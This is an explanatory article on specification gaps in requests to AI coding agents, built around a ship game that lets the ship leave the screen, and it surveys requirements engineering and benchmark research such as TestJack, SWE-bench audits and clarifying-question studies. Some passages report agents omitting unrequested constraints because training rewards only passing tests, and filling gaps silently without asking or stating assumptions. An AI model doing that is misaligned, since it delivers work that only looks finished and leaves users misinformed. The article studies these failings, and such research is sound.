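# Specification gaps in requests to AI coding agents, and how reviewer agents catch missing constraints

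## What is a specification gap?

A specification gap is a behaviour that a program needs a rule for but that the request does not cover. Programmers have always met such gaps when writing software for other people, but the subject has become more important with AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit code over many steps to fulfil a request. A person can now ask for a whole program in one sentence, and the agent decides whatever the sentence left open. Some set-ups add a reviewer agent, a model instance that examines another agent's program and reports faults for that agent to repair.

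Here, "specification" means everything the coding agent receives about what the program must do, from a single sentence to a long document. A requirement is explicit if the specification states it, and implicit if the specification doesn't state it but the user still expects the program to meet it.

### A ship that leaves the screen

Suppose someone types the request "make a game in which I steer a ship with the arrow keys". The coding agent writes a game with a canvas (the rectangle of the web page in which the game appears) 800 pixels wide, and on it a ship 40 pixels wide. The program keeps the position of the ship's left edge in a variable called x. At the start x is 380, which puts the ship exactly in the middle. The program redraws the picture 60 times a second, and in every frame in which the player holds the right arrow key it runs this line:

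```
x = x + 5
```

The left arrow key subtracts 5 in the same way. The program is now a game with a ship that the arrow keys steer, so it meets every part of the request.

If the player holds the right arrow key, the ship's right side touches the edge of the canvas after 76 frames, when x is 760. After 84 frames, or 1.4 seconds at 60 frames a second, x is 380 + 84 × 5 = 800 and the whole ship is out of view. Holding the left key from the starting position instead moves the ship out of view in the same time, when x is −40. In both directions, x keeps changing for as long as the player holds the key. Holding the right key for ten seconds brings x to 3,380, and the player must then hold the left key for 8.6 seconds just to get the ship back to the edge. No error message appears, because 3,380 is a valid value for x.

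The usual repair is one more line, which runs after each move:

```
x = min(max(x, 0), 800 - 40)
```

The inner part replaces any value below 0 with 0, and the outer part replaces any value above 760 with 760. Programmers call this clamping. The upper limit is 760 because x marks the ship's left side and the ship needs 40 pixels to the right of that point. Tile Based Worlds, a tutorial on game programming, ends its movement code with a line of the same form, for a game 300 pixels wide.

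Clamping is one of several boundary rules that well-known games use to handle an object reaching the edge of the screen.

| Boundary rule | In the ship game | What the player sees | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | keep x between 0 and 760 | the ship halts at the edge | *Space Invaders* |
| Wrap round | if x > 800, set x to −40; if x < −40, set x to 800 | the ship leaves on one side and returns on the other | *Asteroids* |
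| End the game | if x < 0 or x > 760, the player loses | touching the edge is fatal | many versions of *Snake* |
| Scroll the view | let x grow, and shift the whole picture by 380 − x | the ship stays in view while the world slides past | *Super Mario Bros.* |

With scrolling, the original line x = x + 5 is correct, and the missing code belongs in the part that draws the picture. So nobody can tell from the movement line alone whether it is faulty.

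The program needs some rule to keep the ship in view, because the user asked to steer it and cannot steer a ship they cannot see. However, the request gives no reason to prefer stopping the ship at the edge of the screen over wrapping it round to the other side. A reviewer agent, or a person, can therefore fault the original program for having no such rule, even without knowing which one the user had in mind. If the program wraps the ship round, the reviewer's own expectation that it would stop is not grounds for faulting it.

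*Revealing Invisible Requirements*, a Modern Analyst article for business analysts, distinguishes two kinds of requirements that fit these layers fairly well. Implied requirements are necessary because of some other requirement, while assumed requirements are ones people expect without having expressed them. The user wants to steer the ship, which implies that it must not vanish for good. If the user also pictured the ship stopping dead at the edge, that is an assumed requirement. The article adds that nobody will ever document all the requirements of a system.

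### Gaps and other faults

A specification gap is different from an ambiguity. "Steer" is ambiguous because it could mean that the left and right keys slide the ship sideways, or that they turn its nose while another key fires the engine. A reader can point to the word that has two meanings. The gap about the edge of the screen can't be traced to any word in the request, so a request can be clear in everything it contains and still have a gap.

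IEEE (1998), the association of electrical and electronics engineers, distinguishes ambiguity from incompleteness in its recommended practice for writing requirements documents. A document is unambiguous if every requirement stated in it has only one interpretation. To be complete, it must, among other things, define the software's responses to "all realizable classes of input data in all realizable classes of situations". The request for the ship game doesn't define what happens when a player holds the right arrow key while the ship is at x = 760, so it is incomplete under any reading of "steer".

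A stated requirement that the agent codes wrongly can have the same visible result as a specification gap. Suppose the user had written that the ship must stop at the edge, and the program clamped x to 800 instead of 760. The ship would stop out of sight, because x marks its left side. The player would lose the ship after 1.4 seconds, as in the original game, but here the user stated the constraint and the agent failed to carry it out. Measuring how well agents follow stated requirements therefore reveals little about how often they supply unstated ones, and vice versa.

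Anyone can recognize a crash as a fault without a specification, such as when the program reads a variable that does not exist and the game freezes. But the ship game keeps running at 60 frames a second with an empty canvas, and only someone with an idea of what the game is for would call that a fault.

Not every omission matters. The request also leaves out the ship's colour, but few users would reject a game over it. According to IEEE, a good requirements document leaves such choices open, limiting the range of valid designs without fixing a particular one. It is harder to decide which unstated rules a program must still follow, and doing so requires separate tests.

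### Constraints, invariants and the world outside the program

The rule that the ship must stop at the edge is a constraint, meaning a limit on what a program may do or on the values it may hold. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard for requirements work, defines a constraint differently, as an externally imposed limitation on a system, on its design or implementation, or on the process of developing it. That includes limitations such as a prescribed programming language, which doesn't come up in the ship game.

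An invariant is a constraint that must hold at every moment of every valid run. For a ship that stops at the edge, the invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ 760 in every frame. A limit on how long the game takes to load is a constraint but not an invariant, because it applies only at the start. Invariants also depend on the boundary rule. In a game with wrapping, the ship correctly breaks 0 ≤ x ≤ 760 every time it crosses over. All four rules in the table preserve a looser condition, that while the game is still going, the player never loses sight of the ship for more than an instant.

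Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with finding out and writing down what a system must do, has a precise account of how gaps like this one arise. It goes back largely to Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, define a requirement as a desired relationship among things in the environment, by which they mean the world outside the computer. A specification, in their sense, is narrower than in the sense used above: it describes only how the machine behaves where it meets that world. The step from one to the other relies on facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students based on the pair's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", gives the name "domain assumption" to a statement of such a fact.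 With K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the condition for a finished job is

K, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the assumptions and the specification together, the requirements follow.

Jackson and Zave illustrate this with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the control program cannot detect an entry. It receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can only lock and unlock the barrier. It can keep non-payers out only because of two facts about the turnstile: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. If either fact were false, people could enter without paying even if the program followed its specification exactly.

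The zoo in the same example requires that the number of entries never exceed the number of coins, which is an invariant in the sense above. A programmer might instead assume that coins and visitors must alternate. The zoo does not want that, because it would inconvenience teachers who arrive with groups of children.

The condition fails for the ship game. K includes the facts that the canvas shows only positions from 0 to 800 and that a player may hold a key for any length of time. S is that the program adds 5 to x in every frame in which the player holds the right key. It does not follow that the player can always see the ship, because holding the key for 84 frames moves it out of view. The derivation would work if K also included the assumption that players always let go in time. Writing assumptions down is useful because it exposes ones like this, which nobody would accept once they saw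 it written. Zave has since written that the environment is "the only thing" in requirements, not merely the most important one.

The standard classroom example is Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry et al., 2020) presents a simplified version in which the requirement was that reverse thrust be available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification made it available exactly when a sensor detected pulses from the wheels. The two are equivalent only if the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway and the sensor detects that they are turning, but wheels can slide on standing water without turning.

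### Why the standards ask for so much in writing

Standards bodies therefore advised writers of requirements to state constraints and assumptions even when they seem too obvious to mention. In its 1998 text, IEEE recommended ranking requirements by importance, partly because ranking makes customers think harder about each one and reveals their hidden assumptions. IEEE also considered any document containing "to be determined" incomplete, and said each such entry should give the reason the answer is missing, the name of whoever must supply it, and a deadline. IEEE lists the 1998 text as superseded by the first edition of the joint international standard, in 2011. The 2018 edition replaced that one, and ISO/IEC/IEEE confirmed it in 2024.

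NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for its engineers, includes questions about whether any requirements are missing, whether the writers have stated all their assumptions, and whether they have considered undesired events, such as operator error, and specified how the system must respond. It recommends wording prohibitions positively rather than with "shall not". This is mostly a point of style, because "the ship shall remain within the canvas" and "the ship shall not leave the canvas" rule out the same programs.

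*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) applies this tradition to requests for language models. Its fullest template has separate headings for constraints that restrict valid behaviour, invariants that must hold in all valid executions, and negative requirements (behaviours the system must not exhibit). The template also covers edge cases. Someone filling it in for the ship game would be prompted to consider the border under at least three headings.

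These documents were all written with human readers in mind, and a human programmer who found a gap in a specification could ask about it. IEEE also advised the customer and supplier to write the specification together, because customers seldom understand software development well enough to write a usable one, and suppliers seldom understand the customer's problem well enough. Onagh and Nayebi argue that working with language models removes these chances to clarify ambiguities and negotiate assumptions, because the prompt becomes the specification and the model turns it directly into code. Their argument is plausible, but their experiment does not test it by comparing people with models, since all 72 participants wrote their programs with the help of a chatbot.

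### Would a person have remembered the edge?

A human programmer can also let a ship fly off the screen, as a student's project log for a spaceship game suggests. In the first stage of the project, described in Marling School's *2.2.1 Cycle 1*, the student sets up the game with Phaser 2, a programming library for browser games, on a canvas 400 pixels wide. The tests include pressing the arrow keys and pressing A and D. The ship moves from side to side in both tests, and the student records a "Pass" for each. The code on the page contains no boundary rule. It gives the ship a default sideways speed of 200 pixels a second, so the middle of the ship would reach the border from the centre of the canvas in one second.

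The screen edge comes up in the third cycle, described in Marling School's *2.2.3 Cycle 3*. The aim is to add boundaries that keep the player on the screen, because moving off it "causes issues when playing, as the player can't see their sprite" (the image that represents an object in a game). The fix is a single line that turns on a Phaser setting called collideWorldBounds. The student reports little difficulty with it and adds a test, which is to press the keys and check that the ship stops at the edge.

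One log is too little evidence to show what programmers in general do. The student may have had the boundaries in mind from the start and scheduled them for later, and an experienced game developer might well have typed the line on the first day. But the student wrote steering code, tested it and marked the tests as passed while the ship could still leave the screen, and the reason given for the repair reads as if the student learned it by playing. If so, the third cycle protected this game more than the student's foresight did, and a coding agent that hands over its program after the first cycle has no later cycle in which to discover what is missing.

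A second student at the same school had a similar experience with a different game. In Marling School's *2.2.2 Cycle 2*, the pseudocode for the up and left keys moves the player's character a fixed amount per key press without checking the character's position. The next cycle, also numbered *2.2.3 Cycle 3*, adds a camera that follows the character, which the student had already described in the design. The two students therefore arrived at different boundary rules for the same kind of project. That cycle also closes a gap unrelated to edges. The game had no minimum time between jumps, so a player could fly by repeatedly pressing the jump key. The student added a pause of between half a second and one second.

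## When does an unstated constraint count as a requirement?

An agent that built the ship game exactly as requested can answer complaints about the edge of the screen by pointing out that nobody asked for anything to happen there. If a judge may add requirements after seeing the program, any program can fail, and the verdict depends on what the judge had in mind.

Some benchmarks (sets of tasks with automatic tests) have treated agents unfairly in this way. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, the agent reads a report of a problem and changes the project's code. The project's developers wrote the tests knowing the fix, but the agent sees only the report. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks. According to Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. The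 audit covered tasks that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if every other task is sound.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), a project in which models resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs, includes a more extreme example. The public report of one issue proposes capping a list of threshold values at one. The developers instead put positive infinity at the front of the list, and the hidden test checks for that value. An agent that followed the report's suggestion would fail the test.

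### Why people leave requirements out

These cases show that judges can go too far, but they don't show that only stated requirements count. People leave things out of requests for good reasons. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this habit with two older ideas, one from the philosophy of language and one from product design.

Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" describes rules that cooperative speakers follow, including the maxim of quantity, which is to say as much as the exchange requires and no more. A user therefore doesn't need to say that the ship must not disappear for good, because the agent should already know that. But cooperative speakers are also supposed to mention whatever their listeners couldn't work out, so a user who wanted the ship to stop at the edge, and would have been unhappy with wrapping, should have said so.

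The second idea is the "must-be" feature, which Noriaki Kano and three co-authors described in 1984. Customers get no particular pleasure from having such a feature but are annoyed when it is missing. They take it for granted, so they seldom mention it when asked what they want. Kano's questionnaires therefore include two questions about each feature, one about how customers would feel if the product had it and one about how they would feel if it didn't. A player would probably be indifferent to hearing that the ship stays in view but would complain if it vanished. The same player might be content whether the ship stops at the edge of the screen or wraps around to the other side, in which case neither behavior is a must-be feature.

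Both ideas depend on shared background. Yao and colleagues accept that an omission is harmless when a task's author and reader share that background, and call the task underspecified when they don't.

Whether an unstated constraint counts as a requirement also depends on how the judgment will be used. In a benchmark, a failed test lowers the agent's score, so a test should fail only for something the agent could have known. A reviewer agent reports a missing constraint so that it can be fixed. If a game has no rule to keep the ship on screen, the user wants one added no matter who was at fault. A constraint can therefore be too uncertain to count against an agent in a benchmark and still be worth reporting.

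### How TestJack sorts requirements

TestJack, the method that Yao and colleagues built, audits programs that have already passed a benchmark's official tests. It uses the task prompt, the agent's submission and a reference solution that the benchmark supplies as correct. The audit has four steps:

1. An audit agent splits the prompt into separate testable clauses. For each clause it records whether the official tests cover it and whether the submission implements it.
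2. Where the agent suspects a fault, it writes a new test, which must fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution.
3. A reviewer agent compares the new test with the prompt. It accepts tests of what the prompt requests or of "a necessary and ordinary consequence" of that, and rejects tests that add demands of their own.
4. TestJack classifies the requirement behind each test that survives.

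The second and third steps guard against different mistakes. Tests that a model writes from the prompt alone may check for the wrong result, and running them on the reference solution exposes the error. If the model only compared the submission with the reference, it would count every difference as an error, including choices that the prompt left open.

In the fourth step, a requirement is explicit if the audit agent can quote a clause of the prompt that states it. One task asked for a new database column to store the paths of album images. A submission added the corresponding field to the program but never created the column. It passed because the only official test checked how the program collected filenames, but it was wrong because the prompt had asked for the column.

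If there is no clause to quote, q is implicit, and the question becomes whether a reader could have inferred it. Yao and colleagues write B<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>(P) for the implicit behaviour that the author of prompt P intends, and B<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup>(P) for the part of it that a reader can infer from P. The trouble lies in the difference between the two:

Δ(P) = B<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>(P) \ B<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup>(P)

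This is behaviour that the author expects and the reader has no way of knowing about. Nobody can observe directly what a reader is able to infer, so the method uses the evaluated models as its sample of readers. It looks only at trials, meaning individual attempts at the task, that passed the official tests. A model skips q if most of its passing trials on the task fail the new test for q. The ratio ρ(q) is then "the fraction of models with passing trials that skip q":

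ρ(q) = (models that skip q) / (models with passing trials on the task)

| Can the audit agent quote a clause for q? | ρ(q) | Class | What a failed test means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | any value | necessary, explicit | the submission is wrong |
| No | at most 1/2 | necessary, implicit | the submission is wrong |
| No | more than 1/2 | ambiguous | the prompt is underspecified |

The ratio counts models, not trials, so a model with many attempts cannot dominate it. Suppose one model has 20 passing trials, of which 18 fail the new test, and two other models have two passing trials each, all of which pass it. Then 18 of the 24 trials (75%) fail, but only one model in three skips the requirement, so ρ(q) = 1/3. The requirement therefore counts as necessary, and the 18 submissions are wrong.

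Across five benchmarks, the audit found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing trials (34.4%). That figure combines explicit and implicit requirements, so it doesn't measure how often agents miss unstated constraints. Yao and colleagues also applied the classification to tests from a smaller version of the audit, which examines a few submissions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. They found at least one ambiguous requirement in 34 of 128 tasks from three benchmarks.

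Two of these tasks illustrate the ambiguous class. One asked for a flag recording whether a scrolling log is following its newest entries, but the prompt didn't define the flag for a log with automatic scrolling switched off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case, while all 30 submissions set it to true because the view was at the end of the log. In the other task, a program monitors a service and reports when the service has recovered, along with a count of consecutive successful checks. The reference resets the count to zero just before reporting, while all seven submissions report the completed count of two. The first case is an ambiguity in the sense used earlier, and the second is closer to a specification gap. TestJack labels both "ambiguous", and a sentence and an example in each prompt would have resolved them.

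### Where the ratio goes wrong

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that skipping a requirement is different from being unable to infer it. An agent may recognize a requirement but leave it out because training that rewards passing tests doesn't reward behaviour the tests don't check. The software that runs the agent may also instruct it to make minimal changes, or several models may misread a task in the same way. A clear requirement can therefore be classed as ambiguous because most agents skip it.

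An implicit requirement counts only if at least half of the models meet it, so the method cannot attribute an omission to the agent when most models miss the same unstated constraint. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what agents leave out. If five out of six models let the ship fly off the screen, ρ is 5/6 and the method attributes the failure to the prompt, although any player would call it a bug. The result also depends on which models are in the sample. If a newer group usually handled the edge of the screen correctly, the same omission would count as an error.

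The audit also can't catch faults that the reference solution shares. If the reference lets the ship escape too, a test for that fault fails on the reference, and the audit discards the test. Because the method starts from submissions that passed, it also doesn't help an agent whose correct program failed an unfair official test, which was the problem in OpenAI's audit.

### Stricter rules for hidden tests

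Other researchers restrict what a hidden test may check, so that they do not have to estimate what a reader could infer. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of coding agents that turn recurring collaboration problems into shared rules. Its evaluation standard allows hidden test instances but not hidden requirements. For example, if a task asks for a program that sorts names, a hidden test may supply names the agent has never seen, but it may not require the program to remove duplicates as well.

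This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. The main text of the same paper describes the held-out cases as testing "withheld requirements", which seems to conflict with the rule. In the main study, the teams using Relic passed 25.89% of the visible cases and 17.28% of the held-out ones. If the held-out cases only apply known requirements to new inputs, the lower pass rate may mean that the programs fit the visible examples too closely. If they contain new requirements, part of the difference may come from agents failing to guess them.

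*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge et al., 2026) applies a similar rule to 72 programming tasks in the Godot game engine and makes it easier to check. Each task gives the agent a written brief and a game project with one example scenario, and the judge then runs the agent's code in other scenarios. The judge may penalize the agent only for breaking a rule that the brief states or that the agent could discover in the project. Before building a task, its designers list every fact the tests depend on, and they must add to the brief any fact that is missing from the project. The designers' instructions call penalties based on undisclosed rules "mind reading" and forbid them.

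The designers may still hide individual situations from the agent, as long as the brief states the rule that covers them. One brief requires a character to climb steps up to a certain height from any direction. In the example scenario, the character approaches a step from one side. In a scored scenario, it approaches from the other side, and a wall too high to climb stands further along.

The rule makes the penalties fair, but a "discoverable" requirement can still take a lot of reading to find and be hard to implement. The same brief deliberately leaves most of the expected behaviour unstated and tells the agent to "reconstruct it from the codebase". It does give the 0.1-second delay before the character starts to fall, which would be hard to guess. The benchmark's tasks in existing projects contain 17,599 lines of game code on average, and the best of 20 combinations of model and agent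 software solved 43% of them.

### What each rule says about the ship

These rules give different results for the two complaints about the ship game, that something must happen at the edge and that the ship must stop there.

TestJack's audit agent has no clause to quote for the first constraint, but the request to steer implies it, so the agent would probably accept a test that allows any of the usual boundary rules. The requirement's class then depends on how many of the other models skip it. If two of six skip it, ρ is 1/3 and the original program is wrong, but if four do, ρ is 2/3 and the fault is in the request.

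A test that requires the ship to stop adds a requirement that isn't in the request, so the reviewer should reject it before anyone calculates the ratio ρ. The method depends heavily on the reviewer here because ρ measures how common a behaviour is among the models, and a common behaviour can still be optional. Suppose the reference solution stops the ship and the reviewer accepts the test. If most models also stop the ship, ρ will be low, and TestJack will classify stopping as necessary and mark a program wrong if its ship wraps instead.

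Under the rule Du and colleagues use, stopping is a hidden requirement that a test may not check for. The broader complaint is debatable. Holding the right arrow key for ten seconds is arguably just another instance of steering with the arrow keys, which the request mentions, but keeping the ship in view is arguably a separate requirement that the user should have stated.

Both complaints are weakest under the rule that Che and colleagues follow. The request contains no boundary rule, and the agent has no existing project to find one in, so a benchmark designer would have to add a sentence before penalizing the agent. Adding "The player must always be able to see the ship" would make the original program wrong but still allow both stopping and wrapping. To require stopping, the designer would have to state that requirement or supply a project that already includes it, such as one whose documentation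 specifies that every ship halts at the border.

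## Why do coding agents leave out constraints that nobody stated?

When an agent delivers the ship game without a boundary rule, its reasoning may never have covered the edge of the screen. The agent may also have considered the edge and left out the rule because nobody mentioned it. The program looks the same either way, so researchers have to vary the request, the model or the training to find out which happened. The best-supported explanations are that models fill gaps with unreliable defaults, pick one interpretation of a request that allows several, and continue when they could ask for clarification. Training and instructions may also discourage unrequested work, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

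### Defaults that shift

If the request doesn't specify what happens when the ship reaches the edge, the program's behavior there depends on the model's defaults. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured such defaults by leaving requirements out of prompts and checking whether the output met them anyway.

They collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts, a model's brainstorming and an analysis of faulty outputs, and at least one of three human annotators approved each requirement. They then built 240 prompts that each stated some of a task's requirements and omitted the rest. In the main comparison, each prompt stated ten and omitted ten. Python scripts or language models checked the outputs, and the language models agreed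 with human judges 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. But omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Models were best at guessing format requirements, which they reliably met in 70.7% of cases. They were worst at guessing requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather when it could affect the user's plans, which they reliably met in 22.9% of cases. A boundary rule is similar because it makes no difference until the ship reaches the edge.

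The guesses were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When it changed, the rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much for omitted requirements as for stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A user whose coding agent has always kept ships on the screen therefore can't assume that the next version will do the same.

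Writing every requirement into the prompt can replace failures to infer a constraint with failures to carry out a stated one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 of the 20 requirements in one prompt, the average rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o, for example, became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples.

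Developers were not good at choosing which requirements to write down. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts even when nobody stated them. Only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, the kind that models most often miss. An automatic search for the most useful subset of requirements cut prompt length by 41% to 45% and raised average accuracy by 3.8%.

None of the three main tasks involves writing a program, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't apply to the ship game. The study also includes a smaller test with a coding agent that builds websites. The agent met 44.1% of the requirements with a prompt shared by users of the code editor Cursor, and 47.4% with a version 72% shorter. The explanation that defaults vary is well supported for written answers and plausible for programs, but this study doesn't show how often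 a default leaves out something that matters.

### One reading, repeated

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that when a request allows several different programs, models often write the same wrong one every time they are asked. Some research tools rely on the programs being different. ClarifyGPT, for example, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks the user a question if they behave differently.

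They call this semantic collapse. Let I(d) be the set of programs that fit a task description d, and P* the one that the user intends. Two programs P and P′ count as equivalent if they give the same output for every input x in a test set T:

P(x) = P′(x) for all x in T

The procedure asks the model for one program at a time, groups equivalent programs, and stops when a second group appears. If k programs in a row fall into a single group even though I(d) contains more than one program, the model has collapsed onto one reading. The collapse is benign if that reading is P* and detrimental otherwise. In the experiments, a collapse counts as detrimental when all k programs behave alike and none passes the benchmark's tests.

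One task asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whole or decimal, on every attempt, but the tests check for the largest whole number. Both readings fit the description, and the model never indicated that there was a second one.

The study tested three models on three sets of Python tasks and on versions of those tasks that other researchers had deliberately made worse. The versions with missing requirements come closest to specification gaps. On the incomplete tasks in the MBPP set, ten programs in a row behaved alike 50.3% to 66.1% of the time, depending on the model. With 25 programs, the range was still 43.4% to 59.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 84.1% chance of getting at least one of ten programs right from the original descriptions, but a 45.9% chance from the incomplete ones.

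The rates of detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1-mini, with ten programs per task, were:

| Tasks | Original description | Altered description |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% |

LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, is the exception. Its descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for missing text. The problems are also hard, so a model can repeat the same mistake because it can't solve the problem rather than because the description is incomplete. The measure doesn't separate these causes, so the increase from the original to the altered description is better evidence of the effect of gaps than either rate alone.

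A detector that looks for disagreement finds nothing when a model collapses, so agreement among programs doesn't show that a request is complete. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question only if its programs differed, so the right-hand column of the table is also the share of tasks on which it delivered a wrong program without asking anything. Disagreement is still useful evidence when it occurs, since the altered descriptions raised it by a factor of 2.79 on average.

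Sampling more programs helps, but it soon becomes expensive. If k programs all agree, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that another one would differ is at most ε, where

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

At 95% confidence, ten agreeing programs only bring ε down to about 26%. Reducing it below 1% takes about 300 programs per task, which would cost an estimated $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

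In the ship game, if ten programs all let the ship leave the screen but move it at different speeds, the detector will generate a question about speed but not about the screen edge. It can also miss a difference between programs if the test inputs don't expose it. Holding the right key for 50 frames puts the ship at x = 630 whether or not the program clamps its position, so a program that clamps and one that doesn't count as equivalent. To tell them apart, someone has to think of the edge and include an input that takes the ship past it.

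*CONTRA* (2026) starts from possible questions rather than from differences between generated programs. It generates programs under different answers to a question and checks whether they behave differently. With four coding agents, it had the best combined score among the methods compared for asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. This approach could reveal that a ship might either stop at the edge or wrap around, even if the model always writes a ship that stops, but only if the candidate questions include one about the edge.

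### Carrying on without asking

A coding agent could avoid many wrong guesses by asking the user. How often agents ask depends heavily on whether their instructions mention asking, and in most experiments on clarifying questions, the instructions do. *ClarEval* (2026), for instance, tells agents to ask if an instruction is ambiguous or lacks critical details. Such experiments provide little evidence about what agents do when nobody mentions asking.

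In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. Without explicit prompting, the agents almost never asked for the missing information. When the prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked no questions about 44% of the shortened reports, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked none about 81%. Qwen 3 Coder asked none about any report, even when the prompt said that asking questions was critical to success.

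A model that asks many questions may not be detecting missing information. Llama 3.1 asked about 43% of the shortened reports and 46% of the complete ones, so its questions were unrelated to whether information was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better under the strongest prompt. It failed to ask about only 18% of the shortened reports and asked about 3% of the complete ones.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On tasks that ask for information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. All the models together asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted and 53% were about one the user had already stated. These aren't coding tasks, but they show that newer models also rarely ask questions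 and often ask about the wrong things.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave coding agents a tool for asking a simulated person. Human annotators had removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. The tool supplied a missing piece only if a question was about that piece. Half the tasks involved database queries and half involved changes to software projects. On the software tasks, with three attempts each, the results were:

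| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The success rates are low partly because an agent had to fill every gap in a task to pass. The designers also chose gaps that nobody could guess, and kept a task only if the models they tried it on solved it at most 5% of the time without asking. A missing rule for the edge of the screen is easier to fill, since any of the usual boundary rules will probably satisfy the user. The experiment shows that agents often fail to ask when they need to, but this would cause fewer problems in an ordinary game than the success rates suggest.

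Some gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the query tasks when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the written task. The student with the spaceship game also seems to have noticed the missing boundaries by playing it.

Stronger reasoning doesn't seem to make up for this. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted information from 419 programming problems and told six models to ask a question whenever a problem was ambiguous. The deleted details included edge cases, such as what to return when no valid solution exists. More reasoning made the models' code more accurate but barely helped them notice what was missing.

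Data from actual use is more encouraging. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. That figure doesn't show how many gaps the agent didn't ask about, because it is a share of stops rather than of requests that needed clarifying. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

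An agent can also proceed and say what it assumed. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Models from Qwen and Google often filled in missing information without asking or mentioning it, while most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions. A note such as "I assumed the ship should stop at the edge" would let the user object before playing the game. But an agent can write that note only if it noticed there was something to decide.

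It is less clear whether a person would have asked in the same situations. Vijayvargiya and colleagues cite earlier research on dialogue for the claim that human developers ask for missing information, but they did not give their shortened reports to human programmers to test it.

### What training rewards

Coding models learn partly through reinforcement learning. A model writes programs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal teaching example of a scoring function, which gives a program 1.0 if it passes its tests and 0.0 if it doesn't.

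Suppose a test for the ship game simulates holding the right key for ten frames and checks that x is 430. The original program and the one with clamping both score 1.0, so training on that score doesn't favor the one that keeps the ship in view. An unrequested rule can also lower the score. If the tests come from a version that scrolls the view, x should reach 800 after the key is held for 84 frames, but the clamped program scores 0.0 because it stops at 760.

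But a test that checked whether the ship stays visible would reward a boundary rule, so the problem is what the tests cover, not the use of tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes a related point about training models to write tests: rewarding one property, such as running without errors, does not directly establish an improvement in another.

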